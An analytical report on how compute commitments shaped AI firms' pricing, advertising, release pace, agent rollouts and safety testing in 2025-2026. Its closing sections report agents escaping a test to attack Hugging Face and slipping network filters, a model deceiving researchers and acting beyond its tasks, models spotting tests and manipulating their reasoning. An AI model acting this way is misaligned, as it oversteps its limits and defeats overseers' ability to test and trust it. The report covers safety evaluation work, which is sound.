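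Spare capacity could have played some part. The Indian working day falls mostly during the American night, so Indian users can use chips that Americans leave free. But Perplexity, a start-up that relied heavily on other companies' models and data centres, had to buy the computing it gave away, so spare capacity can't explain its offer. Three competing offers within four months, the last two less than a week apart, look much more like a contest for users in a large market.

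OpenAI and Google also competed for university students. In April 2025, OpenAI offered American and Canadian students about two months of ChatGPT Plus for free, and two weeks later Google offered American students its paid plan free for more than a year.

### Price cuts in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in one set of tests at 40% of the cost per task, according to Huxiu. Anthropic soon responded with Claude Opus 5.5, which cost 40% as much per token as Fable 5.1 and could match it on most tasks. In its fourth week, Opus 5.5 accounted for 33.4% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

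Anthropic was paying extra for short-term compute at the time, so it is unlikely that it cut prices to fill idle chips. It had just lost its price advantage to a rival. Anthropic could also charge less for Opus 5.5 than for Fable 5.1 and still earn as much profit per chip, if the new model needs much less computing to do the same work.

It is less clear that spare chips explain Google's low price. Google owns so many chips that it may have had some to spare when it priced Gemini 4 Argon below GPT-6 Astra in October. But it also sells compute to Anthropic, which wanted more, so it could probably have sold the spare capacity there. Google also had a strong reason to win developers back with a low price, because its models had been behind for some time. Huxiu quotes no reason from Google or Anthropic for their prices.

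### Why OpenAI turned to advertising

In 2024, Altman called advertising in ChatGPT a "last resort". By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had announced computing deals worth more than $1 trillion, and the Financial Times reported how the company hoped to pay for them. ITPro's summary of that report lists advertising, a share of purchases made through ChatGPT, and cheaper plans in more countries. OpenAI also aimed to double the share of ChatGPT users who paid, then about 5%.

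This is good evidence that the cost of its computing commitments pushed OpenAI towards new sources of income. But late in 2025, according to Burch, OpenAI paused its work on ads to respond to improvements in Google's Gemini. It had already made the commitments, yet for a time it put keeping up with a rival ahead of earning money from its users.

OpenAI announced the ads on January 16, 2026, saying they would let more people use ChatGPT without paying or with fewer limits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the ads to diversify its income before a possible share sale. When the test began in February, OpenAI connected the ads to computing costs, writing on its page *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026) that the free and Go plans need "significant infrastructure" and that ads help pay for it.

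Two days before OpenAI's January announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Google has at least as much compute to fill as OpenAI, but it can pay for Gemini with income from its other businesses. This suggests that OpenAI turned to ads more because it needed income than because it needed to fill its chips.

OpenAI's advertising business was bringing in $100 million a year in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. By the end of August it was bringing in $1 billion a year, and ads were available in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar's figure for early December was $3 billion, but Huxiu explains that this projects a full year's revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest shopping days in the United States.

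Even so, advertising pays for very little of OpenAI's planned computing. The company's July forecast for computing spending averages about $171 billion a year, and $2 billion from advertising is just over 1% of that. Subscriptions and sales to businesses have to bring in far more.

Free use of ChatGPT kept growing. Weekly users rose from about 800 million in the autumn of 2025 to 1.2 billion in December 2026, and most of the new users did not pay. The share who paid rose from about 5% to about 8%, although the later figure includes business subscriptions and the earlier one may not. If OpenAI had cared only about reducing its computing bill, it would probably have tried harder to limit free use, especially during the spring shortage.

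Advertising complicates the prediction, however. A free user's extra messages used to only cost OpenAI money, but some now earn money too, so a company that needs income may want more free use as well as more subscribers. By the estimate above, ads still cover only about a third of the cost of a free user's compute, so OpenAI would need to earn more per user or serve each one more cheaply to cover that cost.

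OpenAI shifted its focus further towards income on December 3, when it made time-discounted revenue its main measure. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $96 from a Go subscriber next year counts as $80 today. Gaining free users still has some value by this measure if those users are likely to pay or see ads soon.

In the memo announcing the change, Brockman wrote that the more efficiently OpenAI uses compute, "the more we can put compute to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). He wrote this after OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. A company with many idle chips would have little need to free up more, so the memo is some evidence that the stall had not left OpenAI with a large surplus of compute. OpenAI also has not given up on free users. A person familiar with its plans said it still intends to increase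 weekly users, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

### Whether advertising pays for free access

OpenAI and its supporters reply that wide access is good for the public and that advertising makes it possible. Friar defended the ads in January by saying OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity and not only "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Kim (2026) makes the fullest case in *Of course they’re putting ads in AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most people use chatbots to write emails, look things up or get advice, and Kim argues that few of them will pay for that. Only 5–10% of ChatGPT's users were paying at the time. To serve a billion people free, a company needs income besides subscriptions.

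A student who gets free help with algebra benefits whether OpenAI offered it out of generosity, to beat Google or to sell advertising. But ads brought in about $1.80 per user in 2026, which probably did not cover the cost of serving free users. Subscribers, business customers and investors paid the rest, so free access could shrink if investors became less willing to fund it. Advertisers also tend to pay less to reach people in poorer countries, where many people can't afford a subscription.

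Critics worry more about how the ads will affect the product. Altman said in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that he liked that users knew advertisers hadn't influenced their answers. OpenAI says ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. It also says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend using ChatGPT, though longer conversations give it more chances to show ads.

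People on the free tier can refuse ads, but OpenAI then gives them fewer free messages a day. OpenAI could offer this choice whether or not it had idle chips. The choice is easiest to understand as an exchange in which people get less computing if they bring in no advertising money.

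## How often models are released and how agents are rolled out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released 13 main models in 2025 and 13 more in the first eleven months of 2026. Their computing commitments grew enormously over that time, but the pace of main releases barely changed. The companies did add more cheap models, and they promoted agents much more heavily. Agents also do more to use the companies' computing capacity, because a single task can take as much compute as a hundred chat replies.

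### The release record

The table below includes a model if it had a new name and was, at launch, the company's most capable general-purpose model available to the public. It leaves out cheaper lines, such as Anthropic's Haiku and Google's Flash, and single-purpose models, such as those for coding. It also leaves out models reserved for approved organisations and updates to models already on sale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a similar category of numbered releases, excluding their minor variants.

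Most dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and Google's list of changes to its Gemini service. The older ones come from launch announcements.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 6) | Claude (Mar 14), Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 13) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13), o1-preview (Sep 12) | Claude 3 (Mar 4), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 9) |
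| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Claude 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
| 2026, to November | GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 17) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13) |

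Some launches were spread over more than a day. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to members of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to 9to5Mac. GPT-6.2 Astra reached developers on November 18, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

The next table shows the median number of days between a company's consecutive main releases. Each gap is counted in the year it ended.

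| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All three | Main releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 | 126 | – | 133 | 6 |
| 2024 | 156 | 106 | 118 | 118 | 5 |
| 2025 | 98 | 75 | 238 | 87 | 13 |
| 2026, to November | 75 | 70 | 165 | 73 | 13 |

The pace of main model releases changed most between 2024 and 2025, and much of that change came before the largest contracts. The three companies released eight main models in the first eight months of 2025, an average of one a month. From September 2025, when reports of OpenAI's $300 billion Oracle contract appeared, they averaged 1.2 a month. Anthropic signed its $517 billion of deals during the same period. If commitments on this scale drove main model releases, the pace should have risen more.

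### How the count can mislead

Some of the jump in 2025 comes from naming. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, all under the same name. OpenAI withdrew the last one after four days because the model had become too eager to agree with users. If each update had counted as a separate release, OpenAI's total would have risen from five in 2024 to eight in 2025, instead of from two to five.

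Previews also distort the count. Google's list includes Gemini 2.5 Pro five times between March and June 2025: once as an experimental version, three times as a preview and once as a finished product.

Counting cheaper models would change the results even more. Google released four new versions of Flash, its fastest-moving line in 2026, between May and September. Including them would cut Google's median gap for the year from 165 days to 52. The table also leaves out Gemini 4 Neon, which appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* on November 23, and Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon costs the same as Argon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, so it is probably a sister model rather than a successor. Adding either Neon or Carbon would lower Google's median to 93 days.

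The median gap between Anthropic's releases of generally available Claude models of any size fell from 65 days in 2025 to 23 days in 2026. Most of the increase in release frequency came from cheaper models sold alongside the main one.

Outside counts disagree for similar reasons. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counts the flagship models of seven companies and finds that the average gap between one release and the next, from any of the seven, fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Seven companies that each released a model every 56 days would together average one every eight days. Tunguz, in *Model Release Exhaustion*, finds no upward trend in the major companies' monthly releases since November 2025, and about three and a half months between large improvements in the best available model. *Plotting AI model release cadence* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding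 up, while Meta's releases levelled off after April 2025. Meta owns far more computing capacity than most developers, so having a lot of chips is not enough to produce frequent releases.

### What could explain the pace

If companies release models to use spare chips, releases should slow when chips are scarce and speed up after new data centres open. New models should also come with lower prices or looser usage limits, since they use spare chips only if people use them more than earlier models.

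If rivalry drives release timing, companies should release models within days of one another, whether or not they have chips to spare. Releases have clustered this way several times. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 came out within 11 days in November 2025, and Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra came out on three consecutive days in September 2026. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) says GPT-5.5 came out only six or seven weeks after GPT-5.4 partly because of fierce competition for business customers.

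OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day twice in 2026, on February 5 and September 22, but this could be a coincidence. Each company had about a dozen launch days in roughly 230 working days, so even if they chose their dates independently, there was about a one-in-eight chance of two or more matches.

AI-written code and research should gradually speed up releases, especially at the companies that use agents most. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). They were also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Yet OpenAI took 56 days to produce GPT-6 Astra and another 75 to produce GPT-6.2 Astra, no faster than in the spring. The faster research may have produced larger improvements or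 more side models instead. Agents can also cause delays. OpenAI paused some training after a group of its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The last explanation is that companies have become better at improving a model they already have. Training a model from scratch can take months, but a company can train an existing model further on better data or harder exercises. In August 2024, OpenAI said it was constantly changing GPT-4o by adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods. This would lead to series of small version updates at similar prices, with occasional larger jumps. Anthropic's Opus models fit this pattern well, since Anthropic charged the same price per token for every version from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. However, price is only a rough guide to what is inside a model, and a company can train several models from scratch at once.

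The last two explanations are about how quickly a company can produce a new model. A company that has become faster at training could also be motivated by rivalry or spare chips, which are reasons to want new models sooner.

### Releases before and after new chips arrived

The shortage of early 2026 is good evidence against the spare-capacity explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic released three main models in March and April, when Anthropic was cutting its customers' usage. OpenAI's 49-day gap before GPT-5.5 was its shortest of the year. From May to November, as more chips arrived, the three companies released eight main models, a slower monthly pace than during the shortage.

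Anthropic's two shortest gaps between releases, of 42 and 12 days, ended on May 28 and June 9, soon after its May 6 deal with SpaceX. This timing fits the idea that computing commitments speed up releases, but Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.8, the May release, largely before the chips from that deal arrived. Fable 5, the June release, belongs to the same class of model as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and kept to invited organisations because it can find security flaws. Fable 5's release date therefore probably depended on safeguards as well as chips. Anthropic's next gap was 84 days, despite the added capacity. The new chips seem to have made it easier to serve customers, and Anthropic raised its usage limits for developers on June 26.

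A shortage of computing capacity can also be a reason to release a model. In March 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that takes over when paying users reach their limits on the larger one. An efficient new model can also replace an old one that takes more computing to run. In May OpenAI said it was retiring older models to serve newer ones better, and in September Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users to keep enough capacity.

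New models also don't always bring in more work. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 within 100 days, and Mowshowitz lists customers' dislike of all three among the reasons for its slower growth in the third quarter.

Price cuts are a more direct way to get computing capacity used, and OpenAI made two in the summer of 2026. On July 30, three weeks after launching the GPT-5.6 family, it cut the price of the smallest model by 80% and the middle one by 20%. On August 21, it cut the price of the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 20% for input and 33% for output. Neither cut came with a new main model, so they look more like a search for customers than anything in the release schedule does. But Anthropic had launched Opus 5 on July 24 at a lower output price than Sol's, so OpenAI also had a competitive reason to cut prices.

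An even simpler way for companies to use chips that stand idle at night is to discount work that can wait. Since 2024, Anthropic has offered half-price processing to developers who don't need results right away, which lets it run their work when other customers need less computing and sell those hours without releasing anything new.

### When too few chips held a model back

A GPU shortage limited who could use GPT-4.5 when OpenAI released it on February 27, 2025. The model was OpenAI's largest yet and very expensive to run. Developers and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got access at launch, but subscribers to the $20 Plus plan did not. Altman wrote on X that the company had wanted to launch on both plans at once but had run out of GPUs. He said it would add tens of thousands the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers.

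The shortage therefore limited how many people got the model at first but didn't change the launch date. Even with more chips, OpenAI announced on April 14, less than seven weeks after the launch, that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers. It released the much cheaper GPT-4.1 the same day.

In March 2025, a new image generator brought ChatGPT a flood of users who turned their photos into cartoons in the style of Japan's Studio Ghibli. Weinbach (2025) writes in *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* that when a company moves chips from training and research to serving users, its next models take longer. Weinbach adds that xAI had to make a similar move when Grok became popular in India. In early April, Altman postponed GPT-5 by a few months, citing several reasons, including technical difficulties and the need for enough capacity to meet demand.

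In these cases, companies delayed releases because they didn't have enough compute to meet demand. New capacity can then speed up releases by removing that delay, even if there is no pressure to use it. Someone looking only at dates could easily mistake this for a company rushing to fill its data centres.

### Why agents use so much compute

An agent works in a loop. The model processes its instructions and outputs a request to use a tool, for example to open a file. Software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then generates the next step. A task with 50 steps needs about 50 calls to the model, and in each call the model processes more text than in the one before.

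Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 50 calls adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Over the whole task, the agent sends the model 2.95 million tokens. Most of them are repeats, so the provider can save work by caching, or storing the processed form of earlier text. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, the task would cost about 80 cents with caching and about $6 without it. A chat reply that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost 0.7 cents, so even with caching, the task costs as much as about 115 chat replies.

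Measurements of how many tokens agents use are scarce. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and that groups of agents working together used about fifteen times as many as chats. Tasks have grown since then. In April 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Opus 4.7 for coding tasks that take over 30 minutes and have "token budgets in the millions". A budget of one million tokens equals nearly 700 of the chat replies above, although an agent may not use all the tokens a customer allows.

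Tokens are also an unreliable unit over time. Anthropic's models since Opus 4.7 split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones. A customer's bill can therefore rise by about 30% for the same work, even if the price per token doesn't change.

Better agents may use less compute for each task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task in a computer-use test, versus about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Total compute use still rises if customers respond by giving agents more than twice as many tasks.

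Agents are also useful to a company with idle chips because they can run at night, when demand is low. A person can read only so many chat replies in a day, but can leave several agents working overnight without necessarily adding to the daytime peak.

### Who pays for the extra use

When customers pay by use rather than a flat subscription, the provider earns more from each additional step an agent takes. Businesses that pay Anthropic this way provide about 80% of its revenue and brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this came from agents, but much of its business is in coding, where agents are common.

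Unlike free tiers, agents can therefore both keep chips busy and help pay for them. A company with a large compute bill has good reason to promote agents even if it has no idle chips, because a paying agent customer brings in far more revenue than someone who occasionally asks a question.

The companies also offer customers ways to use less compute. Anthropic lets them set a hard limit on what an agent session may spend, and lets a cheap model do most of a task while asking a more capable one for advice. OpenAI added monthly spending caps in July 2026, and in October it stopped charging for the time its hosted agent machines wait between turns. A company that only wanted to increase compute use would be unlikely to offer these features. However, they also make customers less afraid of surprise bills, and so more willing to try agents.

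### How companies rolled out agents

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Anthropic | Begins hosting and running customers' agents | Optional |
| May 19 | Google | Begins hosting and running customers' agents | Optional |
| May 28 | Anthropic | Opus 4.8 works at high effort | Default |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Agents can run on a schedule | Optional |
| July | OpenAI | The agent program Codex becomes the main ChatGPT desktop app | Default |
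| September 10 | OpenAI | Begins hosting and running customers' agents | Optional |
| September 10 | Anthropic | Its servers can approve an agent's actions | Optional |
| October 23 | OpenAI | Agents can run on a schedule and plan their own follow-ups | Optional |
| October 30 | OpenAI | A model can approve an agent's requests for permission | Optional |

Anthropic began hosting agents about two weeks after it changed its usage limits so that subscribers reached them faster at peak hours. That timing suggests it didn't launch such a compute-intensive product to use spare chips. Google followed within six weeks and OpenAI after about five months, which suggests that each was trying to match its rivals.

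The changes to permissions matter because an agent that stops to ask a person uses no compute while it waits. Under Anthropic's new setting, its servers check each action and then run it, refuse it or ask the customer. In OpenAI's version, a model decides, and OpenAI charges for the tokens the review uses. Both settings keep the agent running and save people from approving hundreds of harmless steps. Customers have to turn them on, so neither company was forcing them to accept longer runs.

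Defaults have more influence because many people never change them, but some changes to them increased computing and others reduced it. Anthropic's high-effort default makes Opus 4.8 do more computing per task. OpenAI reduced the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January and February 2026, saying that users preferred faster answers. This also saved compute shortly before the worst of the shortage.

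Some permissions became stricter. In October, Anthropic stopped its hosted agents from opening web addresses that hadn't already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message or a search result. It did this to make it harder for an attacker to trick an agent into sending out private data.

The companies mostly gave convenience and security as their reasons. Anthropic said that customers would no longer have to manage their own scheduling software, OpenAI offered to handle recovery when something went wrong, and Google stressed that its agents run in isolated machines. None mentioned spare capacity, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, because a company with idle chips would be unlikely to advertise them.

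Free credits look more like an attempt to create demand. On October 7, Anthropic began giving subscribers to some of its more expensive plans monthly credits for running their own apps and agents, according to its *Release notes*. Three weeks later, OpenAI offered eligible Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in credits. OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing by then, so it may have had chips to spare. But Anthropic made its offer first, just after a quarter when it was short of chips.

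## Time spent on testing before release

Compute commitments may leave less time for testing if they make companies release models sooner. In 2025, OpenAI gave some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. But news reports attributed the shorter testing time to competition, and the change came before OpenAI signed its largest compute contracts. In 2026, when its commitments were far larger, OpenAI slowed the release of one model because of its hacking abilities and held back another that fell short in safety tests.

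### What testing consists of

The quickest tests are automated. Software gives the model thousands of questions or tasks and scores the results. The tasks can run side by side, so a company with twice as many chips can finish in about half the time.

A company may run many of these tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests to look for cases where a model had reached real computers, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Even if each run had cost $100, they would have cost about $14 million in total. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

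Other tests depend on people. In red-teaming, experts try to get the model to do harm, such as helping with a weapon or breaking into a computer. They need time to learn what the model can do and to follow up on surprises. Some companies also train a copy of the model on specialised material to see how much a determined criminal could get out of it. This takes custom data and outside experts as well as chips, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

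When tests find a problem, engineers have to change the model or add safeguards, then test again in case the fix didn't work or caused a new problem.

Extra chips may do little to shorten testing, as a hypothetical schedule shows. Suppose automated tests take 8 days and experts, working at the same time, need 15. Engineers then spend 7 days on fixes and 5 days rerunning the automated tests, for a total of 27 days. Doubling the chips would cut the total only to 24.5 days, because the experts would still need 15 days. If the experts started 10 days before training ended, the process would take 20 days after training with the original number of chips, but the experts would spend those first 10 days examining an unfinished model.

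More computing also can't make a test reliable if the model recognises it as a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline" for similar reasons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

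Reading a model's written reasoning has helped testers, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the method was becoming less reliable, as Kahn reports. GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning, and some models can complete complex tasks without writing any. Testers therefore need new methods, which take time to develop, just as companies are releasing models more often.

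### From six months to a few days

The best-known evidence of shorter testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report based on accounts from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, and the tests had become less thorough. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

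The Decoder describes two other complaints about OpenAI. The company had promised to train special copies of its models to test for dangerous misuse, but had done so only with older, less capable models. It also tested intermediate versions, known as checkpoints, and then kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required the special copies, and said it was open about its methods.

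The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent much of those six months making GPT-4 behave better as well as measuring its risks. It was also building many of its tests for the first time, and could reuse them for later models.

But automation addresses only part of the complaint. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with a few days would probably have missed them unless an automated test for them already existed.

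### What testers have had since then

Companies describe many of their tests in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, but they rarely say how many days each tester had. The cases below also draw on a 2024 Washington Post report and a report by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. Apollo Research, another outside group, tests models for deception.

| Model | Tester | Time before release | Version tested | Limits and results |
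|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside experts | About six months | Early and later versions | Some dangers took two months to find |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | About a week | Not stated | Staff had to meet a launch date |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About three weeks | Earlier checkpoint | Little time and only simple agent software |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo Research | Not stated | Early version | Apollo advised against releasing that version |
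| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Two early versions | The model often recognised that it was in a test |

METR had three weeks with o3, but OpenAI may have given other groups less time, so this doesn't contradict the Financial Times. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that the model would probably have scored higher with more effort. A short test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

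Opus 4 shows why testing a model early can be useful. Apollo found that an early version was unusually willing to deceive, and Anthropic had time to work on the problem before release. Anthropic said the final version was much better, but readers had to rely on the company's own tests.

Apollo found no serious misconduct by Opus 4.6 in the time it had to test the model. But the model showed so many signs of recognising that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. A new kind of test would therefore have helped more than an extra week of the same tests.

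These cases show that outside testers usually get weeks at most and often see something other than the final model. The cases are too few and too different from each other to show whether testing time fell between 2025 and 2026.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks the company is moving too fast. He worked on the reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there and left in the autumn of 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup stop one mistake from causing a disaster.

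OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson was in a good position to see whether testers had enough time, but he blames the company's culture and does not say how many days they had. OpenAI didn't give a number in its answer either, so it is unclear whether testers now have longer.

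### What shortened the tests

The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com also names the Chinese company DeepSeek as a rival. Neither report mentions idle chips, the compute bill or a revenue target.

OpenAI's situation in April 2025 also points to competition as the reason for the testing cuts. The company had just announced a $40 billion funding round, so it wasn't short of cash, but it was short of chips and had just run out of GPUs for the launch of GPT-4.5. Its $300 billion contract with Oracle was reported only five months later. The cuts therefore came before the largest commitments, when OpenAI had no obvious spare chips to put to use.

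A large compute bill could still have made the competition feel more urgent, because a company that loses customers to a rival also loses income it needs to pay the bill. Its staff might just call this "competition", so the reports can't rule it out.

Frequent releases also make thorough testing harder. In 2026, the median gap between releases of OpenAI's main models was 75 days. Testing each model for six months would have meant testing two or three at once, and rivals would have released newer models before the first test ended. If the number of testers grows more slowly than the number of models, each model gets less attention, even if no manager decides to cut its testing.

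OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for releasing a model but no minimum number of days for testing, which leaves the company room to shorten tests. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

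The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has no such exception for large computing bills. This again suggests that OpenAI saw competition as the more likely reason to relax its requirements, although a company would be unlikely to write an exception for its own bills into a safety policy.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

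OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or restricted several models in 2026, after their computing commitments had grown. They gave safety or security as the reason each time.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations | It can find security flaws |
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra and expands testing | It may have "critical" hacking abilities |
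| August | OpenAI confirms a pause in some training | Agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| September 25 | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models again | Agents had gone beyond their limits |
| September 28 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not meet OpenAI's safety bar |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after early tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. By OpenAI's definition, a model has these if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised more testing before any release and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

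The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after that announcement, and the gap since its previous main model was shorter than usual for the company in 2026. OpenAI may have done much of the testing before August 7, and it first released the model only to members of its cybersecurity programme. Still, four weeks is little time to test and secure the first model it had rated as a critical cybersecurity risk.

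*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) also gives safety as the company's stated aim.

The second pause came after an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another 3. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

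A pause in training does not necessarily mean more testing before release. The September pause also delayed some evaluations. ChatGPT and the service for developers kept running, so OpenAI could still earn money from its existing models. But it also decided to start a new training run instead of restarting the one in which the agent had escaped, which meant giving up computing it had already paid for. Sunk-cost bias would lead a company to continue the old run.

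OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

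OpenAI's next main model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have. During that time OpenAI's revenue stopped growing. If the company had expected a steady rise to about $63 billion a year by the end of November, it lost about $1.1 billion in sales over two months. Only part of that can be due to not releasing GPT-6.1, since rivals had also released strong models and cut prices. OpenAI couldn't have known the cost in September, but it gave up a planned launch while facing a very large compute bill and preparing to sell shares.

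OpenAI also had political reasons to be seen acting carefully. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump. These cases are also weaker evidence about ordinary releases, because the tests or the agents had produced something alarming. In an ordinary release, nobody knows what another two weeks of testing would find.

After its own models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today. A company that cared above all about keeping its chips in use would have been reluctant to take those engineers off product work.

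### Whether a shortage of chips made waiting easier

OpenAI and Anthropic were both short of compute when they made some of these decisions. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. That week, Altman told staff that OpenAI might join rivals in a voluntary slowdown.

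Pausing training can free chips to serve customers, if the chips suit that work. A company that is turning subscribers away therefore loses less by pausing than one whose chips would stand idle. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for pausing and has not said how it used the chips, but the shortage would have reduced what it lost by doing so.

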